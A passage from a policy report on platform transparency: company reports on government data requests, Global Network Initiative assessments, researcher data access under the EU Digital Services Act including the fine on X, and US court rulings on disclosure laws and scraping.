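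*Mixed traditions*, a study of telecoms companies' reports, counts only two technology companies worldwide that published reports on government requests for user data in 2012. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked about the agency's surveillance, including its collection of data from American internet companies. By November 2015, around 60 companies had followed Google in publishing such reports, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Center Co-Chaired Project Sheds Light on Government Data Requests to Companies* (2015).

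Growth then slowed. Access Now, a digital rights group that keeps an index of the reports, complained of stagnation in 2019, and *Mixed traditions* cites the group's count of 71 companies in 2020. Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* also includes companies that report only on how they moderate users' posts, so later totals would not be comparable.

The reports probably lasted because companies had little reason to stop publishing them. A high number of requests draws attention to the police and intelligence agencies that made them. The reports also require little extra work, since a company's lawyers have to record and answer each request anyway. The totals reveal no user's personal data and nothing the company could sell, so the usual reasons for closing research tools do not apply.

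Companies also had customers to reassure. After the Snowden leaks, people and businesses outside the United States had reason to worry about storing their email and files with American companies. A report showing that authorities had asked about a few thousand accounts, out of hundreds of millions, could ease some of that worry. Once most large companies published reports, a company that stopped would have risked looking as if it had something to hide.

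### What American law lets companies report

The reports are much less informative about national security requests. The FBI can send a company a national security letter, which demands records such as a user's name and billing history but not the content of messages. The government can also use orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which may cover content and usually need approval from a special court. Recipients generally have to keep both secret. Until 2014 the government classified even the total number of these requests a company received, according to *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

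On 11 June 2013, within a week of the first Snowden stories, Google asked for permission to publish how many national security requests it received. It petitioned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a week later, and Facebook, Microsoft, Yahoo and LinkedIn filed similar motions. On 27 January 2014 the government offered to settle by letting companies report each type of request in bands of 1,000, or all of them together in bands of 250. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that neither option let a company say it had received no national security letters. The companies dropped their cases and called the change "a very positive step" in a joint statement, reproduced in Microsoft's *Response to US Government Announcement on Increased Transparency Regarding National Security Orders* (2014).

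In 2015 Congress wrote these options into law in the USA FREEDOM Act and added two more. The legal reference site FindLaw reproduces the text, which lets a company choose one of four formats:

| What the company reports | Width of each band | Frequency | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and FISA orders separately | 1,000 | Twice a year | 180 days for FISA orders |
| Letters and FISA orders separately | 500 | Twice a year | 180 days for FISA orders |
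| One combined total | 250 | Twice a year | None |
| One combined total | 100 | Once a year | One year |

The lowest band starts at zero in all four formats. Suppose a company that reports in bands of 250 receives 12 national security requests in the first half of a year and 240 in the second. It reports "0–249" both times, so readers cannot see the twentyfold increase. If it receives 250 in the next half-year, the published figure changes to "250–499", although the true number has risen by only ten.

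Even when a company reports each type of request separately, the bands can hide which types it received. In the court's example, a company receives one FISA order for content, three for other data, and no national security letters. Using bands of 500, it must report "0–499" for each type.

The government has to be more precise than the companies. *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the official text of the law on govinfo, requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the total number of national security letters each year. The public can therefore learn how many letters the government sent, but not how many went to Google or Microsoft.

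### Twitter's lawsuit

Twitter was not part of the 2014 settlement and wanted to publish more. On 1 April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report on the requests it had received in the second half of 2013. It proposed giving exact numbers, including zero where applicable, and narrower bands, such as 1–99 for each type of request or 1–24 for the combined total. In September the FBI replied that the draft contained classified information, and Twitter sued.

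The Ninth Circuit ruled against Twitter on 6 March 2023. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech, because the government was restricting what Twitter could say on a particular subject. But it found the restriction passed because detailed figures could show foreign adversaries which services American agencies were watching, and so which ones to avoid. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 8 January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, almost ten years after Twitter sent its draft to the FBI.

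Outsiders cannot easily judge the government's argument, because the court relied partly on classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see. The danger from the 2013 figures alone seems small, since they were nine years old when the court ruled. But Twitter intended to publish such figures regularly, so a victory would probably have allowed it to release much more recent ones. If a service had then reported a rise from zero requests to a few, it could have alerted the people under investigation.

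### X's missing reports

Twitter published its first transparency report in 2012. In July 2022, it published its last full one before Elon Musk's takeover. X did not publish another until September 2024, though a short post in April 2023 gave some totals for the first half of 2022. The September 2024 report covered only the first half of that year, which left out the 18 months from July 2022 to December 2023.

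Cost-cutting is a more likely cause of the gap in X's regular reports than American secrecy law. The gap followed staff cuts, as did the end of free data for researchers. Secrecy law does not explain the gap, because it does not stop companies from publishing exact totals for ordinary police requests. In July 2023, while X was publishing no regular reports, it was preparing to ask the Supreme Court for the right to publish more detail about government requests from 2013.

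Twitter's reporting lasted about ten years before its first material restriction, while Google's has lasted more than sixteen so far. X eventually resumed its reports, but it has not restored free access for academics in general. This is consistent with the idea that the reports cost little to produce and that users and other companies have come to expect them, though these factors did not prevent a two-year gap in X's reporting.

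### Reports by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on government requests. Chatbot conversations can include medical worries, legal problems and plans for a crime, so they are valuable to investigators. The number of requests to OpenAI has grown quickly, according to its earlier reports and the latest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page:

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
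|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Content requests rose elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from growth in ChatGPT use and how much came from investigators learning that they could request conversations.

Anthropic received far fewer requests. In the second half of 2025, it provided data for seven of the 20 non-content requests and both content requests it received. Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, lists reports going back to January 2024.

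OpenAI and Anthropic chose different formats for reporting national security requests. OpenAI reported 0–249 requests for the second half of 2025. Anthropic uses the annual format, which has narrower bands but a longer delay, and reported 0–99 for 2024. The bands do not show which company received more requests, or whether either received any.

### The Global Network Initiative's assessments

Readers can learn little from the number of requests about how well a company handled them, such as whether it challenged a demand to identify a government's critics. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, looks more closely at how companies handle requests. It began in 2008 with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as its first company members, and Drummond cited its principles on free expression and privacy when Google launched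 its first report.

*The Assessment Toolkit*, from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), says that independent assessors examine each member company every two to three years. They read internal documents, interview employees and study how the company handled particular cases. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to follow GNI's principles and is improving.

The assessments have also lasted. GNI completed the first round, which covered its three founding companies, in 2013/14, according to Aung's *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (2025). The fourth round covered 11 companies and included 114 interviews and 88 cases, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). Six companies completed assessments in 2025, including Google for the fifth time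 and Meta for the fourth.

But the public sees only summaries from the Global Network Initiative (GNI). GNI's *Foster Accountability* explains that the full reports go confidentially to its board and a committee of members, so that assessors can review internal documents and sensitive government requests. The summaries can also be slow to appear. GNI released its account of the 2025 assessments in November 2026 and will publish information on the 2026 assessments in 2027, according to Anjum's *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

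The summaries cover procedures more than companies' behavior. The corporate governance discussion in *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes the committees and senior executives who oversee human rights at Google and Meta. It includes recommendations for three companies in their first assessment, such as a dedicated human rights team at Zoom, but none for Google or Meta.

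Two members left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) over related problems. EFF withdrew in 2013 because the Snowden leaks showed that the government had prevented companies from telling other members about its interference with their security. NYU Stern's Center for Business and Human Rights left in 2016. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), it argued that the board had retreated from checking whether companies met GNI's standards, and that the process needed to be more transparent and credible.

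GNI has since let more of its members take part in the assessments, provided they keep the material confidential. This gives human rights groups a better chance to question a company but does not help anyone outside GNI check the board's decision. Confidentiality is reasonable for a case that could endanger a user, but it is harder to justify for an assessor's overall findings about a company, which GNI could publish with sensitive cases removed.

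### Whether other disclosures would last as long

Google and Meta have published the number of government requests they receive for more than a decade, and have let outsiders assess their conduct through the Global Network Initiative for almost as long. The full assessments, which are more likely to embarrass the companies, remain confidential. This contrast suggests that the request reports are a special case.

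Companies publish some unflattering figures. Anthropic reports that it overturned 42,000 account bans in the first half of 2026, when users filed 398,000 appeals. Reports on government requests also show how often a company gives users' data to the authorities, which some customers may dislike. But Anthropic's figures on bans go back only to 2024, so they are not yet evidence that such disclosures last.

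The request reports are therefore good evidence that companies will keep publishing statistics that are cheap to produce and mainly concern someone else's conduct. They are much weaker evidence that companies will keep publishing AI safety test results, which cost more to produce and can show that a company's own product is dangerous.

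## The European right to platform data and its enforcement

Enforcement of researchers' right to data under the Digital Services Act has been slow. In the first eight months after the law's access duty began to apply to X, the company granted access to 12 researchers, whereas thousands of academics had used Twitter's free research track.

The EU first tried a voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation, in which technology companies' promises included sharing data with researchers. In May 2022 a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network, published a report on how platforms could do this while protecting users. Twitter took part. In 2023 the company left the code, soon after closing its academic track, and stopped contributing to the observatory's work on access, according to *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission's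 ruling against X. Other companies dropped some of their commitments before the code became part of the DSA regime in 2025. Companies could leave the code without penalty, but they can avoid the DSA only by withdrawing from the European market.

### Public data and internal data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Both are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad category that includes the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children.

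Article 40(12) covers data that people can already see on the service, such as public posts and how often users have shared them. Researchers apply to the platform, which must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Article 40(4) covers internal data. Researchers apply for this data to a national regulator, which checks the project and sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger security or confidential information.

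For example, someone studying false claims about a vaccine could use Article 40(12) to collect public posts and their view counts. They would need Article 40(4) to learn how often the recommendation system had shown those posts to teenagers.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible | Internal |
| Who vets the researcher | The platform | A national regulator |
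| Must belong to a research organisation | No | Yes |
| Must publish the results | No | Yes |
| In use since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) expected regulators' decisions on internal data to gradually set precedents on questions such as data protection. The fine on X and the Berlin lawsuits concern only public data, and the company itself decides who may study that data.

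### How X handled applications

For the first ten weeks after the duty took effect on 28 August 2023, X had no application form. It later told the European Commission that researchers could have bought access to its commercial API or written to a general email address for questions about EU rules. None of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known of any way to apply for free access, and X received no requests at that address. X's only activity on its academic forum in those weeks was closing discussions in which researchers asked how to get data.

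X opened an application form for data access on 9 November 2023, four weeks after the Commission had asked what it was doing to comply. It approved nobody until 26 January 2024, almost five months after the duty began, and completed a procedure for reviewing applications only that month. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other work.

By 8 May 2024, X had approved 12 applications and rejected 243, an acceptance rate of 4.7%. X's reasons for the rejections are better evidence of a breach than the acceptance rate, which could be low because many applicants did not qualify. In 123 of the rejections, X wrote that the applicant did not appear to want the data "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU.

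The Commission listed 12 of these rejections that it considered wrong, and obtained X's internal records on four. X had rejected one EU-funded project because it concerned misinformation in general, although other large platforms had already given the project data. Another team had shown its early findings to X's engineers, who confirmed in writing that the work was useful, but X's reviewers ruled the project out of scope. The records contained no reason for a third rejection.

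X objected that the Commission had picked the cases where X's handling looked worst. The objection is statistically fair, because nobody can estimate X's error rate from four cases chosen this way. But there were as many disputed rejections (12) as researchers X had admitted in total, and X gave the same reason in half of all its rejections.

The researchers X did approve received six months of access and up to 1 million posts a month, a tenth of the academic track's allowance. X told them about the limit only after approving them. One researcher raised the problem in March 2024 and apparently still had no decision in late September.

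### How the Commission read the law

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Marsh and Seiling attribute €40 million of the fine to researcher access. The rest concerned X's misleading use of "verified" checkmarks and its archive of adverts. The DSA requires such an archive to be searchable, both by people and by programs through an API. The Commission objected that X's archive was neither searchable nor reliable, and had no API.

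The European Commission's reasoning on public data matters to every large platform because Article 40(12) omits many details, including whether platforms may charge fees. The Commission reasoned that platforms "shall give" access without receiving anything in return, and that a price would defeat the purpose of the right. X replied that research grants often pay for data, but the one grant it cited would have covered six weeks of its $5,000-a-month plan. The Commission added that even if platforms could charge, the fee could not exceed the cost of supplying the data.

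X instructed staff in internal guidance to reject applicants without a suitable affiliation, though it said they had never done so in practice. The Commission considers unaffiliated researchers eligible for public data, because the law requires membership of a research organisation only for internal data.

X had also rejected two applicants because they worked outside the EU. It had known this from the start, but sent one of them several rounds of questions over four months before refusing. According to the Commission, the research must concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can work anywhere.

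The Commission also took a broad view of what counts as relevant research. X wanted projects to examine its algorithms or other design features, but the DSA's definition of systemic risk also covers how people use a service. A study of coordinated fake accounts therefore qualifies even if it doesn't examine the recommendation system. A project can include posts from outside the EU if they help explain a risk inside it.

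The most far-reaching part of the decision concerns X's ban on scraping without written consent. The Commission held that a platform must supply public data and must not contractually prohibit eligible researchers from collecting it themselves. Researchers who have only an API that returns posts on request cannot see how the recommendation system responds to a particular user or check whether the API's data is complete.

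X defended the ban by saying that scrapers can overload its servers and that companies such as Clearview had scraped photographs from social media without permission. It added that it was willing to make separate agreements with researchers, but none had asked. The Commission answered that having to get permission first is itself an undue delay, and that X could exempt eligible researchers and still stop everyone else. Marsh and Seiling point out that, in practice, X may still block a researcher who scrapes without asking, and the researcher would then have to prove their eligibility.

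The Commission decided some points in X's favour. It accepted that six months of access is not in itself a breach. It also decided not to count X's unusually detailed questions about applicants' funding and board members as a breach, although it considered some of them excessive.

X also complained about comparisons with Twitter's old academic programme, arguing that if regulators use a company's past generosity as a benchmark, companies will have a reason never to do more than the law requires. This is a reasonable worry, and it applies to any voluntary commitment that a legislature might later turn into a duty. A company should not have to provide 10 million posts a month forever because it once gave them away, but the old programme is good evidence that X was able to comply.

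### Privacy, trade secrets and censorship

X defended its caution partly on privacy grounds. It argued that people could pose as researchers to gather data for competitors or hostile governments, and that analysing large numbers of public posts can reveal sensitive facts that no single post reveals.

The risks to privacy and security are real, but X's refusals to give researchers data did little to reduce them. The European Commission noted that X sold equally detailed data to paying customers, and that its standard rejection email invited applicants to look at the paid plans. Hostile governments can easily afford such plans, so a company worried about them would restrict paid access first. Only a small share of X's rejections mentioned privacy or security.

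Under the DSA's own safeguards, researchers must show that they can protect the data, and platforms should remove or disguise identities unless this would make the research impossible. The law's preamble calls for platforms to protect trade secrets with technical measures, such as secure "data vaults", instead of refusing access. The trade-secret objection is much stronger for internal data, such as details of how a ranking system works, than for posts that anyone can read.

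Some American politicians object to the DSA as a whole. In January 2026 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the decision against X, which they had obtained by subpoena, and called it a "secret censorship decision". Marsh and Seiling reply that the Commission has to publish a version of the decision anyway, and that the part on researcher access concerns data that is already public. Article 40(12), which covers that access, does not require X to remove any posts.

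A more serious version of the objection is that research can lead to removals indirectly. The DSA also requires platforms to reduce systemic risks, so a study that finds a lot of disinformation may become evidence for stricter moderation. X's lawyers told a German court that one such project was a means of interfering in an election, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). But the same data would also help anyone trying to show that platforms remove too much lawful speech. The concern is a reason to limit what regulators can demand in response to research, but a weak reason to prevent the research itself.

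Researchers have become targets in this dispute. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the House committee published the names of European disinformation researchers, and that the United States has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the DSA. The legal right to data is less useful to researchers who fear the consequences of using it.

### X's action plan and appeal

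The fine alone gave no one access to data, but the Commission also ordered X to propose remedies and accepted its revised plan on 16 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to give eligible researchers free access, screen applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape public data. It also promised more information about adverts, better search tools and an API for its advertising archive.

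X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan. An outside auditor will then assess the changes, and X must follow any recommendations.

The European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, had advised on 15 June that the plan was insufficient. It considered X's proposed changes partly adequate, but thought the audit too weak. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

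The Board's objection matters because the audit will be the main evidence of whether X has complied. An auditor could confirm that X has a form, a fee waiver and new terms without finding out whether researchers receive usable data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) suggest comparing what the API returns with what users see. They add that after the first round of audits under the DSA, X replaced the audit firm that had criticised it.

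Bekavac and Palmieri also found gaps in X's promises. X agreed to supply "appropriate volumes of data" without specifying an amount. It also agreed not to forbid scraping in its terms, but it did not agree to stop blocking scrapers by technical means, so it could still lock out researchers whose terms allowed them to collect posts.

Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, suspects that X offered the plan to avoid daily fines and may not intend a permanent change. He cites a tracker that collects researchers' correspondence with platforms and had recorded no applicant getting direct access from X. The tracker depends on volunteers, so it probably over-represents people with complaints, and X's own records show that X had admitted a few applicants. But his main suggestion, that researchers should apply in large numbers and compare the results, is sound.

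X and Musk have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to join the case on their side. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), this is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach the court. The department objects that the Commission is regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction. It also objects that the Commission held Musk personally liable and based the fine on the turnover of everything he controls, ignoring the legal separation between a company and its owner. The EU said it was ready to defend the fine, ABC News reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

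None of these American objections concerns how X treated researchers. If the court agreed only that the Commission had fined the wrong people, the Commission's interpretation of Article 40 could still stand. A ruling that rejected that interpretation would affect researchers' access to data from every large platform. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to take part in the case.

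Companies that challenged other parts of the DSA have mostly lost so far. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the cases. The shopping sites Zalando and Amazon failed to overturn their designation as very large online platforms, and both have appealed. Amazon persuaded a judge to postpone its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but the EU's highest court reversed that decision.

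### The right to sue in Berlin

Researchers can also go to court themselves, at least in Germany. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to its public data, without quota limits, until 30 June. The nonprofit wanted to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference around Hungary's election that April.

The group had lost twice before. In an earlier case about German elections, a court ruled that it had waited too long to seek an urgent order. German judges grant such orders only to applicants who act quickly, usually within one or two months of learning about the problem. For the Hungarian project, the group set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same regional court ruled that German courts had no jurisdiction, and the group appealed.

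The appeal court had to decide where a researcher can sue. Under EU rules, a claimant must normally sue a company in the country where the company is based, which for X means Ireland. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, whose organisations brought the case, describe Irish litigation as too expensive for most research projects. The rules make an exception for torts, which are wrongs that do not arise from a contract. The court treated X's refusal to supply the data as a tort, so the organisations could sue in Germany.

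The court also ruled that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals count as researchers and that Democracy Reporting International was an activist organisation with political aims. It found the request proportionate because it covered only public data from the first six months of 2026.

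*Data access under the DSA*, a summary by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented the group, describes the judgment as final. But the judgment does not bind other courts in Germany or elsewhere. Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet decided whether individuals can enforce the DSA.

The ruling is also most useful for research with a deadline. An election gives a judge a reason to act quickly. Someone studying how hate speech changes over five years would struggle to show the same urgency, and might have to go through ordinary proceedings. Even in this successful case, the court issued its order less than two months before the vote, when much of the campaign the group wanted to follow in real time was already over.

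### What Meta's and TikTok's tools leave out

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached Article 40(12). It objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that gave researchers incomplete or unreliable data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. Meta's binding commitments of November 2026 concern how users report content and appeal decisions, so they do not settle the accusation about researchers.

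Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how many recommended posts were missing from the Meta Content Library and TikTok's Research API. They ran simulated accounts that mostly engaged with political posts, and recorded everything the services recommended to them. The Instagram account ran from July to November 2024, around the US election, and the TikTok account ran in January and February 2025, before the German election. They collected more than 4,000 posts in total, then searched for them in the two research tools.

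They found that researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. On Instagram the main obstacle was Meta's rule that an account needs a minimum number of followers before its posts count as public. Meta has lowered the minimum twice, and Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of the recommended posts each version would exclude:

| Minimum number of followers | In force | Instagram posts excluded |
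|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 to November 2025 | 11.45% |
| 100 | Since November 2025 | 2.47% |

The finding that half of the Instagram posts were inaccessible was therefore based on a rule that Meta has since abandoned. Bekavac and Palmieri repeated the 49.35% figure in July 2026 without giving the current figure. Meta's latest change came within weeks of the Commission's preliminary findings, which may have prompted it, but Meta can change the definition again.

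Neither tool includes live videos or Instagram's short-lived "stories", because these disappear before the tools collect them. Researchers also lose access to posts that users or platforms remove. When Bekavac and Mayer rechecked the TikTok posts in their study in early March 2025, 23% were no longer available. Of the political posts, 54% were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the missing posts had more than a million views.

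Bekavac and Palmieri write that these posts often disappeared because they broke TikTok's rules, but the audit could not establish this. TikTok does not explain why posts are unavailable, and users also delete posts or make their accounts private. Either way, a researcher who collects data a month after an election will see an unusually clean version of the campaign.

The tools also leave out information about the posts they do include. In July 2023, other researchers found that TikTok's Research API supplied 32 data fields about a video, while the website sent 186 to a user's browser. For a single Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 fields in the browser and 100 in the Content Library's API. These ratios exaggerate the loss, since many of the fields are probably of no interest outside the company. But some of the missing Instagram fields appear from their names to record whether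 Meta had limited a post's distribution or detected AI-generated content. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a platform acted on a harmful post.

Usage limits are another obstacle. Meta lets researchers download 500,000 comments a week, and the most-commented post in the audit had about 3.2 million. Collecting all of them would take more than six weeks.

Two accounts cannot represent what everyone sees on Instagram and TikTok, and platforms may moderate more strictly around elections. The audit is more convincing as evidence that particular posts reached users but not researchers. It also depended on scraping, because the researchers needed an independent record to compare with the data from the official tools. If other platforms could forbid scraping, outsiders could not easily repeat the test on them.

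Bekavac and Mayer want the law to treat every post that a platform recommends to strangers as publicly accessible, even if it later disappears. This would preserve evidence of influence campaigns. It would also let researchers keep posts that ordinary people had deleted, so it would need an exception for users who are not public figures.

### New services and the United Kingdom

In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and the gaming service Roblox to its list of very large online platforms, and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. The DSA's strictest duties apply four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they are only now taking effect for these three.

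Reddit will have to admit eligible researchers who have no university post. Reddit's ban on inferring users' health may cause disputes, since harm to public health is one of the risks that the DSA's data access rules are meant to help researchers study.

Article 40 is harder to apply to ChatGPT. Article 40(12) covers what is publicly accessible on a service, but ChatGPT has no public feed, and most of its answers appear in private conversations. Researchers may get more from Article 40(4), for example by asking which news sites ChatGPT's search function cites most often. Requests for the conversations would raise much stronger privacy objections than requests for public posts. The DSA's duties are separate from those in the EU AI Act, which regulates the underlying models.

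The United Kingdom does not yet have such a right, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create one through regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. The regulations would have to specify who qualifies and what they can see. In the meantime, a researcher in London can use the European right to access public data if the project concerns risks in the EU and if the courts uphold the Commission's reading of Article 40(12).

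## American courts on forced disclosure and on data collection by researchers

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. American freedom of information laws let people request records from government agencies, not from private companies, and no federal statute gives researchers a general right to a platform's data.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have required platforms to supply data to approved research projects. Researchers would have applied for approval to the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research. Nathaniel Persily, who had helped design Social Science One, published a draft of such a law in 2021, and senators from both parties introduced the bill in December 2022 and again in June 2023. The 2022 version would also have protected researchers from lawsuits if they scraped public data and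 followed privacy rules. Neither version reached a vote of the full Senate, and the second lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

American researchers therefore rely on state disclosure laws, on data they collect themselves, and on whatever companies have promised.

### What a state can make a company disclose

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient when a law requires purely factual, uncontroversial statements about something the company sells. In *Zauderer* (1985), the leading case, the Supreme Court said that Ohio could require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients owed no legal fees to add that they might still owe court costs. These laws only have to be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

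Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that make a company express views on a contested subject, as the Ninth Circuit did in Twitter's lawsuit over national security requests. The state has to show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive law would work, and few laws pass this test.

California's AB 587, passed in September 2022, raised the question of which test applies to social media. It required companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to post their terms of service and report to the state's attorney general twice a year, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. Each report had to state whether the company's terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give any definitions. Legislators later added a category for the distribution of controlled substances. For each category,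 the company also had to report how many posts it had flagged, how many it had acted on, how often people had viewed those posts, and how many decisions it had reversed on appeal.

X sued in September 2023. A trial judge applied the lenient test, reasoning that the law only required a company to describe its existing policies. On 4 September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* and blocked the parts of the law about the six categories. The appeals court accepted that a platform's terms of service may be commercial speech, but treated the platform's opinions about what counts as hate speech or misinformation as political. It gave the example of a law requiring a company to disclose its managers' political affiliations, which would not become ordinary product facts just because some customers might want to know them.

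California replied that a company with no policy on hate speech could report that it had none. The court thought this made little difference, because the company would face criticism for that answer too. It also found the law broader than necessary. A state might, for example, ask a company whether it moderates a category of content without asking for a definition, or require it to disclose a sample of removed posts. The court did not decide whether those alternatives would be constitutional.

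The ruling is more convincing about the statistics than about the definitions. Companies had already published much of the text that AB 587 required on definitions, and copying it into a report reveals no new opinion. But to produce the statistics, a company might have to fit its own decisions into categories chosen by the state. X included its own figures on hateful conduct in its September 2024 transparency report, published three weeks after the ruling, but California can't require it to keep publishing them.

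X and California settled in early 2025. The state accepted that the blocked provisions were unconstitutional and agreed to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees, Courthouse News reported. The court entered final judgment that March, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

The rest of AB 587 survived. Companies must still post their terms, report changes to them, and describe how their automated moderation works and how they respond to users' complaints. The attorney general's office said it would enforce these duties. Eric Goldman, a law professor and a critic of such laws, doubts in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* that the office will be eager to sue, because a lawsuit would invite new constitutional challenges. He also expects companies to water down what they report.

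### New York's law and the NetChoice ruling

New York passed a similar law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in December 2024, and X challenged it too. A federal judge dismissed the case on 26 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech* (2026). New York can therefore ask platforms about much the same subjects that California can no longer ask about. Federal courts in New York do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, which covers only western states.

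New York also has an older law that requires platforms to accept complaints about hateful posts and publish a policy on how they respond. After a trial judge blocked it, a federal appeals court asked New York's highest court in August 2025 to clarify what it means. Most of that court's judges signalled in June 2026 that they would uphold the law, according to MediaPost's *NY Court Signals Approval Of Law Requiring Platforms To Accept 'Hate Speech'* (2026).

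The Supreme Court has not settled how the First Amendment applies to these laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, it considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts and required them to explain individual removals. The Court wrote that choosing and arranging posts for a feed is protected expression, but it sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Citing *Zauderer*, it told those courts to ask whether requiring explanations would unduly burden a platform's expression.

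The Court had not agreed to review the more general disclosure rules in the two laws, such as Texas's requirement to publish overall moderation statistics. Appeals courts had judged those rules leniently in 2022. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the rules from AB 587 because they did not single out controversial subjects.

The Florida case continues. In June 2026 a judge refused to rule for the state without a trial, finding that legislators wrote the law to counter what they saw as the platforms' liberal bias, according to MLex's *Florida loses bid for summary judgment against challenge to social media law* (2026). A disclosure rule is probably legally safer in its own law than in one written to punish platforms for their politics.

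Other disclosure requirements have had mixed results in court. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that platforms write reports on the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful content. AEI, a conservative think tank, quotes the court's objection that the rule turned companies into censors for the state. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend California's law requiring summaries of AI training data during a lawsuit by xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

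| What the company must disclose | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Its rules for users | In force in California; X did not appeal on this point |
| How its moderation works in general | In force in California, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether it is constitutional |
| How it defines and handles hate speech, disinformation and similar categories | Struck down in California, in force in New York |
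| Risks of harmful content to children | Blocked in California in August 2024 |
| Who paid for political adverts | Upheld against Meta in Washington State, blocked for news publishers in Maryland |
| A summary of AI training data | In force in California during xAI's lawsuit |

None of these laws gives researchers any posts to analyse. A law like the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act might be easier to defend than AB 587 in one respect, because handing over existing records does not require a company to describe its views. But companies would probably argue that the records reveal their editorial choices, and no American court has yet ruled on such a law.

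### Collecting public data without permission

Researchers can scrape public data without waiting for a company to release it or a legislature to require its release, but the company may sue them. For years the most serious threat was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond what one's authorisation allows. The law provides for prison sentences as well as civil lawsuits, so if breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access, a researcher who scraped against them could be committing a crime.

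The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled that he had not broken the Act, because it covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to see.

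The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to public websites in April 2022. hiQ, a data company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn ordered it to stop. The court found that the computer-crime law probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open without a password, because such pages have no barrier to get past.

But the computer-crime ruling did not affect LinkedIn's right to enforce its user agreement. In November 2022 a trial judge found that hiQ had broken the agreement, and the next month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

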